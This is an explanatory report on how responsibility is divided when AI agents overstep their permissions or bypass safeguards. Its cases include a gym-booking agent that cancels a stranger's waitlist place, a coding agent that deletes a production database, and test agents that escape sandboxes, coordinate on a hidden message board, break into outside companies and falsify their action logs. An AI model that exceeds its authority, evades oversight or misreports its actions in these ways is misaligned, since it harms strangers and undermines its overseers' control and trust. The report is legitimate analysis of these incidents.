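# How responsibility is assigned when an AI agent bypasses safeguards instead of using the permissions it was given

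## What separates an agent that uses a permission from one that bypasses a safeguard?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as opening files, sending emails or making purchases, and that chooses at least some of the steps itself. The person who sets the task often does not know in advance what those steps will be, usually because they use the agent to avoid planning each one. An agent can therefore cause a loss that nobody asked for, and someone then has to determine who is responsible.

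Many people assign responsibility according to how the agent was able to do the damage. If it used access that its user had given it, they hold the user responsible. If it broke through a restriction to do the same damage, they feel that responsibility has moved to the AI system or the company that made it. The question is already practical. In Australia, an agent told to get its user into a sold-out fitness class allegedly hacked the booking system, as Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Chesterman (2026) makes a similar distinction in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, writing that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control.

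### The parties, and four ways of being responsible

The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. The developer trained the model or built the agent product. Often there is also a deployer, an organisation that sets up an agent and offers it to users or runs it on its own systems. The owner of the affected system may have had no dealings with any of the others. Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts the model to this list. One company can fill several of these roles. Sources also use these terms differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses "developer" for a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, which is closer to what this report calls a deployer.

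Several parties can share responsibility even when an agent bypasses no safeguard. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks. One agent disabled its own email client at the urging of someone who was not its owner and wanted a secret kept. The paper says that those who could be at fault include the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had configured no access controls, the makers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, and the company whose training left the model open to that kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues argue that the answer depends on whether one is asking how people assign blame, how they should assign it, or how courts determine fault.

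The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four senses of the word from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and gives conditions for each.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind of responsibility. A person is causally responsible for a harm if their act was one of its causes, even if it was not the main one. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm.

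A person is morally responsible for a harm, in the sense that makes blame appropriate, only if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

The conditions for legal liability differ between areas of law. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers. Most serious crimes also require a mental element of intention, knowledge or recklessness (going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk).

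Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI systems, quotes a question about it from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" After an agent has done damage, that means the duty to repair it and keep it from happening again, which can belong to someone who deserves no blame.

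Under this scheme, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot bear blame or liability. Porter and colleagues give two reasons: no legal system treats AI as a legal person, and an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. If they are right, saying that responsibility moves "to the system" can only describe causes or people's reactions. Any blame or liability that the user no longer bears must fall on another person or company, or on nobody.

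### The intuition as a claim

The intuition can be stated as a testable claim that, if the task, the user's conduct and the harm stay the same, an agent's bypass of a safeguard shifts responsibility away from the user and towards the system or its developer. Here, a safeguard is any technical barrier or instruction meant to keep an agent from an act, and a bypass is an act that required the agent to defeat a technical barrier.

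Since "responsibility" has four senses, this is four claims, and some can be true while others are false. The causal claim fails if causation is a yes-or-no matter, because the user's request is a necessary part of what happened whether or not the agent bypassed a safeguard. However, people do judge some things to be more of a cause than others. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, collect such judgments, along with ratings of blame, for stories in which the harm is much the same but sometimes the human chooses the means and sometimes the AI does.

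Saying that responsibility "moves" requires the same care, because it implies both that the user becomes less responsible and that somebody else becomes more so. A jury that divides damages into percentages has to make the two changes match, but blame has no fixed total. The user could become less blameworthy without anyone else becoming more so, which would leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Or the developer could deserve more blame while the user deserves as much as before.

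*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that people typically hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible, and sometimes turn to the manufacturer when the machine behaves differently from its specification. An AI agent that bypasses a safeguard seems to depart from its specification in a similar way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires the model to keep to a scope of action agreed with the user, without exception, even where going further seems to be in the user's interest. It also rules out hacking unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. The analogy with a machine's specification is limited, though, because the *Model Spec* is more a target than a guarantee. The document states that OpenAI's production models did not yet fully match it.

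### One leak, five versions

In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper uses an AI assistant that a software company, the deployer, offers to small businesses. The shopkeeper asks it to write a report on one supplier's prices and send it to a buying group, which is a group of shops that negotiate together. The supplier's customer website has a confidential file listing the discounts its largest customers get. The assistant opens the file and includes the discounts in the report. The other shops demand the same terms, and the supplier loses $20,000.

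| Version | What the supplier had done | How the agent came to open the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | Gave the shopkeeper's account access to the file | The shopkeeper told it to find the confidential discounts and circulate them |
| 2. Granted permission | Gave the shopkeeper's account access to the file | It used the account, which the shopkeeper had connected for the task |
| 3. Open path | Gave the account no access, but left the file unprotected | It came across the file and opened it |
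| 4. Breach of instruction | Marked the file as closed to AI agents | It opened the file although the deployer had told it to obey such marks |
| 5. Bypass | Put the file behind a technical barrier | It defeated the barrier |

Version 1 is included for comparison, and the order in it settles most of the argument about the user. In versions 2 to 5, the shopkeeper always connects an account, types one request, and knows nothing about the file. In every version, the developer has trained the same model in the same way. Versions 2 to 5 differ only in what the supplier did beforehand and what the agent did when it got there.

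That makes the intuition odder than it first looks, because it is unclear why a lock that the supplier fitted, and that the shopkeeper never heard of, should make the shopkeeper less responsible. The same agent may have been at work in version 2, where it had no barrier to break, so the willingness to break through barriers that the lock revealed may not explain the difference.

Despite its label, version 2 also involves a fault by the agent. The supplier let the account read the file, but permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to a dozen other shops. The agent oversteps when it discloses the file, as it does in versions 3 to 5, where it also obtained the file improperly.

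People who share the intuition usually have versions 2 and 5 in mind, but three things change between them. At version 3, the agent loses its authority to open the file. At version 4, it has also been told not to open it, and at version 5, it also has to overcome an obstacle. An experiment or legal rule that compares only versions 2 and 5 cannot show which change accounts for the shift in responsibility. If most of the shift has already happened by version 3, then acting without authority is what matters, and bypassing a barrier is a vivid sign of it.

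Some published rules do draw the line that early. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act through their users' accounts, proposes assigning responsibility to whichever party is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for "out-of-scope execution". The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, for using a compliant agent unlawfully, and for knowingly overriding required warnings. The platform that hosts the account would be responsible for negligence in its basic security, which might include the supplier in version 3. None of these assignments depends on whether the agent had to defeat a safeguard. The provider would be responsible in version 4 just as in version 5, and probably in version 3 too, depending on how broadly one reads the shopkeeper's request. The paper offers the scheme as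 a useful principle and states that its model does not yield a unique liability rule.

An adviser at a security company argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* that accountability falls on the people and organisations that created the conditions for the act, whichever technical steps the agent chose. The argument is about organisations that deploy agents and decide what those agents can access and which tools they have. It fits the software company in the example better than the shopkeeper, who decided very little.

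### Who set the safeguard, and for whom

An agent can bypass a safeguard without wronging anyone. A shopkeeper who has forgotten the password to an old spreadsheet might ask an agent to get past it. If the agent succeeds, it has bypassed a safeguard with full permission, because the password protected only the shopkeeper, who has waived that protection. The five versions therefore also differ in who put the safeguard there and whom it was meant to protect.

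In the table, the supplier took a precaution to protect itself. The shopkeeper and the developer took none, and it is hard to see why either should get credit for the supplier's. Neither of them could waive it, either.

Now suppose the shopkeeper configured the assistant so that nothing can leave the shop without approval, and the assistant gets around this and sends the report anyway. People are probably most inclined to excuse the shopkeeper in this version, but the shopkeeper was also more careful than in version 2, and that may be why people assign less blame. A fair test of whether the bypass itself reduces the shopkeeper's blame has to use a safeguard that someone else set.

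A developer's own safeguard shows both that the developer took precautions and that it foresaw the danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check that reviews the agent's actions blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The public site would have been open to the agent if the check hadn't existed, but because it did, the agent would have had to bypass its own developer's safeguard to publish the report, and the developer could hardly have called the risk unforeseen.

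Developers already rank safeguards by who set them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, its business customers and users, each with a level of authority. Users can lift some of the defaults but not the rules at the top, which exist largely to prevent serious harm to people in general. The supplier has no rank in this order. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction that the model finds on a web page has no authority unless someone higher up gives it some, although the model should take the likely wishes of third parties into account. That is why version 4 needs the deployer's instruction to obey the supplier's marks. Without it, a notice on the supplier's site would be information for the agent to weigh, and ignoring it would be closer to version 3. In practice, the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had no reliable picture of whom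 they served, who else their actions might affect, and what they owed to each.

### When the user removes the safeguards

Sometimes the user removes the safeguard. Suppose the assistant came with a check that would have stopped the report from going out, and the shopkeeper had switched it off to save time. The shopkeeper then seems to bear more of the responsibility.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, began with permission checks switched off. Where the checks were on, users approved 97% of the requests. Although the product calls the setting "bypass permissions", the user does the bypassing, not the agent. Anthropic provides the setting, but warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that skipping the checks can have destructive results and should be done only in an isolated environment.

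American product law has dealt for decades with people who bypass safeguards on machines. In *Robinson*, a New York case of 1980, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand in it. He lost his claim against the manufacturer, even though such a modification was foreseeable, because the employer had consciously bypassed a built-in safety feature and "responsibility for that willful choice may not fall on the manufacturer". Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, quoted that passage for New York's highest court and explained a limit to the rule. A farmer had removed the plastic shield from a post-hole digger after years of use had wrecked it, and had not bought a $40 replacement. He lent the machine to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm in it. The jury put 30% of the fault on the farmer and 67%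 on the companies that designed, distributed and sold the digger. The court upheld the verdict because there was evidence that the shield was badly designed, and removing a guard that has already failed is different from disabling one that works. One judge dissented and thought it obvious that the farmer should pay.

A further exception covers products purposely made to run without the safety feature. In *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, the New York courts describe these as products made to "permit or encourage" such use. An off switch that the developer builds in looks closer to that exception than to a hole cut in a gate, though the warning that comes with it counts somewhat against applying the exception.

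AI companies have begun to argue as in *Robinson*. In a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that the teenager had deliberately worked around ChatGPT's safety filters, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family disputes that account and accuses the company of releasing a model despite concerns about its safety. The case concerns a chatbot's conversation rather than an agent's actions, but the same argument would apply to agents.

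*Robinson* does not support shifting responsibility to an agent that defeats a safeguard. The manufacturer escaped liability because another person had made a wilful choice and could be sued and blamed for it. An agent that defeats a barrier also makes a choice of a sort, but on the view of Porter and colleagues, it cannot take over the responsibility that the user sheds, and nobody else is there to do so. A person and an agent can also each defeat a safeguard in the same incident. Suppose a shopkeeper switches off the developer's check, and the unsupervised agent then breaks through the supplier's barrier. The shopkeeper removed the first safeguard but did not choose to defeat the second. Whether removing the first makes the shopkeeper answerable for the defeat of the second depends largely on what the missing check would have caught.

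## What happened when users' own agents went further than they were asked?

The Australian fitness-class case involved two requests, and people who disagree about who was to blame are often thinking of different ones. ABC News, the national broadcaster, published the story on 10 August 2026, but the events date from April, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report. The reprint names the user as Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who runs an AI company. Bird used OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He sent the agent tasks over WhatsApp, and it had already managed his email and calendar and booked restaurants for him.

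### A gym class, then a waitlist

Bird first asked the agent to book his gym classes. Minutes later, without being asked, it reported a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent booked him into classes that far ahead, whereas the AI Incident Database's entry *Andrew Bird* records only that the agent found a way to do so.

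Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that the system let it cancel other people's places. It had tested this on the person who was first, so it told Bird, "you've moved from #4 to #3 already" (news story quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*).

Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the booking software checked whether people were acting for themselves when they booked or joined a waitlist, but not when they cancelled, so the agent could take a stranger off the list but not put them back. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the end. The agent apologised and promised not to remove anyone else, according to PhoneArena's *Can't get a spot at the gym*. Bird then had it draft an email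 telling the software's maker about the flaw and approved it for sending, but nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place.

Nearly all of this comes from Bird and the agent's own messages. The account is plausible, but the maker of the booking software did not confirm it to the ABC, saying that it does not discuss specific security matters. Bird has since deleted his blog post about it, and he declined to speak to the BBC. One reader of Schneier's blog distrusted the story because it came from someone with a financial interest in overselling AI. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about such stories in general, since a story about a powerful agent going too far also suggests that the technology works.

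### Did the removal come before the question?

The Next Web writes that the agent acted unprompted, and that the ABC reported the first cancellation as happening before Bird had asked for anything. Most other outlets, including Axios, Sigmalive, Cyber Daily and Information Age in *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, report that Bird's question came first and led to the cancellation.

The ABC passage that Schneier quotes is less definite than either version. After Bird asked his question, the agent "came back" and told him that it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list" while testing its capabilities. This shows when Bird learned of the removal, but not when it happened. The agent might have cancelled the stranger's place before he asked, while exploring the system, or afterwards, to find out the answer. The passage slightly favours the later date, because it puts Bird fourth when he asked,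 and he would have been third if the agent had already removed the person in first place. However, he may have been going by an older look at the list.

It matters whether the removal came before or after Bird's question. If it came before, he had only asked for a class at that point, and his question only revealed the removal. If it came after, his question helped cause it, and the dispute is over what he was asking for.

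### Who was to blame for the lost place?

Security researcher Florian Roth held the user responsible, a view The Next Web sums up as "the user pointed at the fence". He argued on X that it is misleading to describe the agent as running loose, because Bird had explicitly asked whether it could move him to first place when no legitimate feature existed for that.

Bird could reply to Roth that he only asked a question. Asking a receptionist whether you could move up a waitlist isn't telling them to cross out a stranger's name. But Roth's case is stronger because the agent had already told Bird that it could get round the gym's booking limit, so he had some idea of its methods when he asked for another advantage. Moving from fourth to first also sets three other people back, so his question involved some disadvantage to strangers, although he had no particular reason to expect that one of them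 would be removed from the list.

Lawrence Bonk of Engadget defended Bird. He couldn't see how Bird might have used the agent more responsibly, since "he just asked the agent to book a gym appointment", and marketing for agents nearly always uses bookings as its example. Bonk leaves out the waitlist question, so his argument defends only the first request. His point about marketing is still a fair criticism of the sellers, because a company that advertises agents for making bookings can hardly call a booking a misuse. The criticism applies less well to Anthropic, because OpenClaw is not its product. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April, though because of running costs, not safety.

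In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, Graham Barlow put part of the blame on a booking system that an agent could hack so easily. He also wrote that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating", and that the companies building them need to add safeguards. Barlow now ends his prompts with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user, leave other people's bookings alone, and ask before doing anything irreversible. If Bird had included such an instruction, the removal would have breached it, and he would have had a much better defence. But he was not necessarily negligent to leave it out, because few people write instructions against things they have never heard of, and the ABC described the episode as possibly the first autonomous cyber attack known in Australia.

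The booking system had a real but separate fault. A second article, The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, holds that the gym's carelessness created an opportunity that the agent took on its own initiative. The system lacked a check that would have protected gym members from one another, so the stranger also has a complaint against whoever ran or built it. That complaint need not reduce one against Bird.

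The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the government agency that publishes Australia's cyber security guidance. The day after the ABC's story, ASD (2026) treated the episode as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent. It noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal. The label fits imperfectly because specification gaming involves achieving the objective, and Bird asked about first place but got third.

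ASD did not assign blame, but its advice divides the work of prevention between individuals and organisations. It advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, withhold broad access, and review what an agent does, particularly when it deals with other people or their services. Organisations that run online services should expect agents to find their weak points quickly. Booking a gym class is already a low-risk task, so limiting the agent to such tasks would not have saved the stranger's place. Requiring Bird to approve each action in advance would have, but he would then have had to do much of the chore himself.

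Hayden Delaney, a lawyer consulted by the ABC, thought that the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or even the operator of the vulnerable system could be liable. He said it would depend on what the user had authorised, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Bird's position on authorisation is better than the headlines suggest, because he tried to reverse the removal as soon as he heard of it. He therefore did not plainly adopt it as his own, which would matter under the agency-law doctrine of ratification.

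### A deleted database

In the same month, an agent running on the same model did far more damage at PocketOS, a company that sells software to car rental businesses. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for another and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used that credential to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, in nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's live data and its recent backups.

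PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reported that the firm hadn't realised the credential would allow that kind of access. The most recent full backup that survived was three months old, and the founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The disruption lasted 30 hours. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that Crane and Railway have since confirmed that the data is back.

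When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", including by running a destructive action nobody had asked for (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026).

Crane called this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will write a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of the chatbot's account. The statement is better evidence that the rules existed, since Crane, who was in a position to know the agent's rules, wrote that it listed specific safety rules.

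If the statement is accurate, the agent also knew less than the one in the gym case, because it believed it was deleting test data. Bird's agent reported that it had cancelled another person's place, so it knew that its action affected someone else.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), Crane blamed his suppliers, writing that failures at two "heavily-marketed vendors" had made the loss "not only possible but inevitable". He criticized Railway more harshly than the agent. Railway's system carried out a destructive command without asking for confirmation, stored backups on the same volume as the original data, and issued credentials that worked in every environment, including the live one. Railway was also encouraging its customers to use coding agents, which matters because a provider that does this should expect some agents to make mistakes.

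Many readers blamed PocketOS. One commenter under the Tom's Hardware article wrote that a firm is responsible for its own data and backups and should not let an agent manage live systems directly. Another asked how a testing tool could reach live data. Someone reposted the opening of Crane's text on a FreeBSD forum, where the first question was who gives an agent enough control to delete both the data and the backups. But another participant replied that PocketOS was paying a provider and that backups should come with the service.

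These are anonymous opinions, but the main criticism of PocketOS is sound. The firm left a powerful credential where its agent could read it. This looks more like carelessness than recklessness, since the firm didn't know how powerful the credential was. Railway's design also made the mistake easy. Crane could present PocketOS as a victim, which Bird could not do. But the rental companies that depended on PocketOS were victims too, and from their point of view, PocketOS had chosen the agent and the cloud provider.

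### Other agents that reporters called rogue

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account in early 2026. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) quotes criticism of the software as "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly", whereas the common intuition would blame Boyd because he had granted the permission that the agent used.

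Engadget mentions an AI assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's email inbox even after the user directly ordered it several times, during the deletion, to stop. This is a clearer breach of instruction than the PocketOS deletion, where the evidence for the rules comes partly from the agent.

An agent can also harm a stranger without bypassing any restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code for a public software project. An agent that submits code to such a project can normally post text there too, so publishing the attack would not have required a security lapse.

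### Where these acts fall among the five versions

| Act | What the agent had been told or given | What stood in its way | Nearest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way round the gym's booking window | A request to book classes | A limit that the software failed to enforce | Open path, with some features of a bypass |
| Removing a stranger from the waitlist | The same request, and probably the question about moving up | Nothing | Open path |
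| Deleting PocketOS's data | A routine task, with rules against unrequested destructive acts | The rules | Breach of instruction |
| Sending 500 messages | Access to the user's messages | Nothing | Granted permission |
| Deleting the Meta executive's emails | Repeated orders to stop | The orders | Breach of instruction |

Two of these placements are open to dispute. The gym limited advance bookings, and the reports agree that the agent found a way past the limit, but not that it made any bookings that way. The limit seems to have been more a stated rule than an enforced one, since the system accepted the bookings or would have. Still, anyone who counts an ineffective limit as a barrier will call going past it a bypass.

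The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The agent ran into a credential problem during its task, then looked for and found another credential that worked. Railway's system accepted that credential, as it was built to do, so the agent could delete the data without breaking through a technical control. But it had no authority to delete the data, and its rules, if the statement reports them correctly, prohibited this.

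None of the five acts is a plain bypass, but news outlets described all of these agents as "rogue" or as having gone rogue. The word seems to mean that an agent did something its user neither wanted nor expected. If people feel that responsibility shifts away from the user in such cases, it can't be because the agent defeated a barrier. That fits the possibility that most of the shift happens as soon as an agent acts without authority. Boyd's case suggests that the shift can happen even earlier, when the agent still has permission but uses it badly. However, he was also the main victim, and people may be reluctant to blame a victim.

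### What a working lock would have changed

If the gym's software had checked identities before cancelling a place and the agent had bypassed the check, Roth's complaint about Bird would still apply, because Bird would have asked the same question. Engadget's defence would also still apply, because Bird would still have begun by asking for an ordinary booking. But Barlow's criticism that the booking system was too easy to hack would no longer be persuasive.

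The PocketOS case is similar. If Railway had required human confirmation and the agent had faked it, Crane would have had far less reason to blame Railway. His critics could still have asked why the agent could access a powerful credential.

In both cases, a working lock would mainly have helped whoever was responsible for fitting it. It would probably have made the developer's position worse, since defeating a lock is harder to pass off as a misunderstanding than walking through an open door. Bird's position would have changed only if he had learned something about the risk from the lock, or if its presence had given him good reason to think that no agent could do such a thing. The second possibility supports the intuition better. A user can reasonably rely on other people's systems to refuse improper requests, and he can say so with more conviction when those systems normally do refuse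 them.

In the gym case, the agent also met a barrier that worked. When Bird told it to restore the stranger's place, the software blocked it from acting for another member. The agent reported this and gave up, although Axios describes agents as machines that "don't stop until they find a way". It may have seen no way through, or it may have had less reason to persist with a repair than with a task. Its removal of the stranger shows that it would use an opening it found, but not whether it would try to get past a working barrier. Companies' own tests provide better evidence on that, because some of the agents in them did get past working barriers.

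## What happened when agents under test reached other people's systems?

In July 2026, two AI companies reported that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three of Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations over an internet connection that Anthropic had told them they did not have. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so.

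The two cases are close to a natural experiment on bypasses, because OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet and Anthropic's did not. But the models, the tests and the number of agents also differed. No outside user set any of the tasks, so neither case involves the person whose blame is usually in dispute.

### How OpenAI's agents got as far as Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but the agent could install software from a package service inside the company. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

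The test left out most of the protection that OpenAI's customers get. The company turned off its classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous hacking, to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that its products have. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

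OpenAI had also not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, caused the rest.

The dates in OpenAI's technical report show that the trouble began two months earlier.

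| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in the package service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | Staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, closed some routes and resumed testing |
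| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into the company | Raised no alarm until 19 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Investigated an alert, linked it to Hugging Face's breach and made its role public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. On the way, they misused an application that somebody else was running at a cloud company. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out.

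The staff who looked into the June alert had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. But OpenAI writes that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage, so they had to decide whether to restart the tests without this information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI more or less agrees, though its two documents of 26 August differ in wording. The technical report states that, in hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. The summary says they "should" have, which comes much closer to admitting fault.

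Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was conciliatory and praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But he spoke on 21 July, five weeks before OpenAI published what its staff had noticed in May and June.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish. In earlier incidents, a person had supplied the malicious intent or the instruction. Human operators directed the state-sponsored spying campaign that used Claude in 2025, and an earlier Claude model broke out of a sandbox after a simulated user told it to.

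### Did the agents know that they were out of bounds?

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

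The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them an impossible task, in which the flaw they were supposed to use could not yield the flag. Within hours, the agents found another way to work out the flag, but they believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would show them how to fool the scorer. The break-in did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check and the agents could have submitted the answer they already had.

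In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found strong evidence that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. They found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

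These remarks are better evidence than the explanation PocketOS's founder later asked his agent for, because the agents under test wrote them while deciding what to do. An agent that writes that an act is out of bounds and then does it has at least understood its instructions.

A small minority of agents refused. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another that would not delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew, one of which wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The refusals make OpenAI's position worse in one respect, because they show that its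 models could recognise the problem and stop, but did so far too rarely to be relied on.

OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its task covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's servers either, so it could not give permission.

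The investigation provides much stronger evidence about the agents' conduct than about OpenAI's. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. The scope also excluded how well the company's safeguards worked and how well it responded. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for answers to those questions, and Covino and colleagues think existing state laws are unlikely to compel fuller ones.

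OpenAI could also redact the researchers' report, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important beyond what they mark in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because three people could not read some 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the researchers found only small, obvious trials of this.

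### Three Claude models and a connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The company found three incidents across six runs.

In each case, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, had left the model connected to the internet without either company knowing.

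Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious consequence.

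Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Before publishing the package, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

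The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, could not reach its fictional target and looked for others. It broke into one company's application, later worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

When Anthropic contacted the organisations, the two that it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Without the review, they might never have found out.

### A bypass or an open path?

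Anthropic wrote at the end of its July account that OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models had "accessed the internet via an open path". It judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure, in which people set up the test badly, than to an alignment failure, in which the model behaves in a way its developer did not want. It added that the distinction between the two kinds of failure was not "perfectly sharp".

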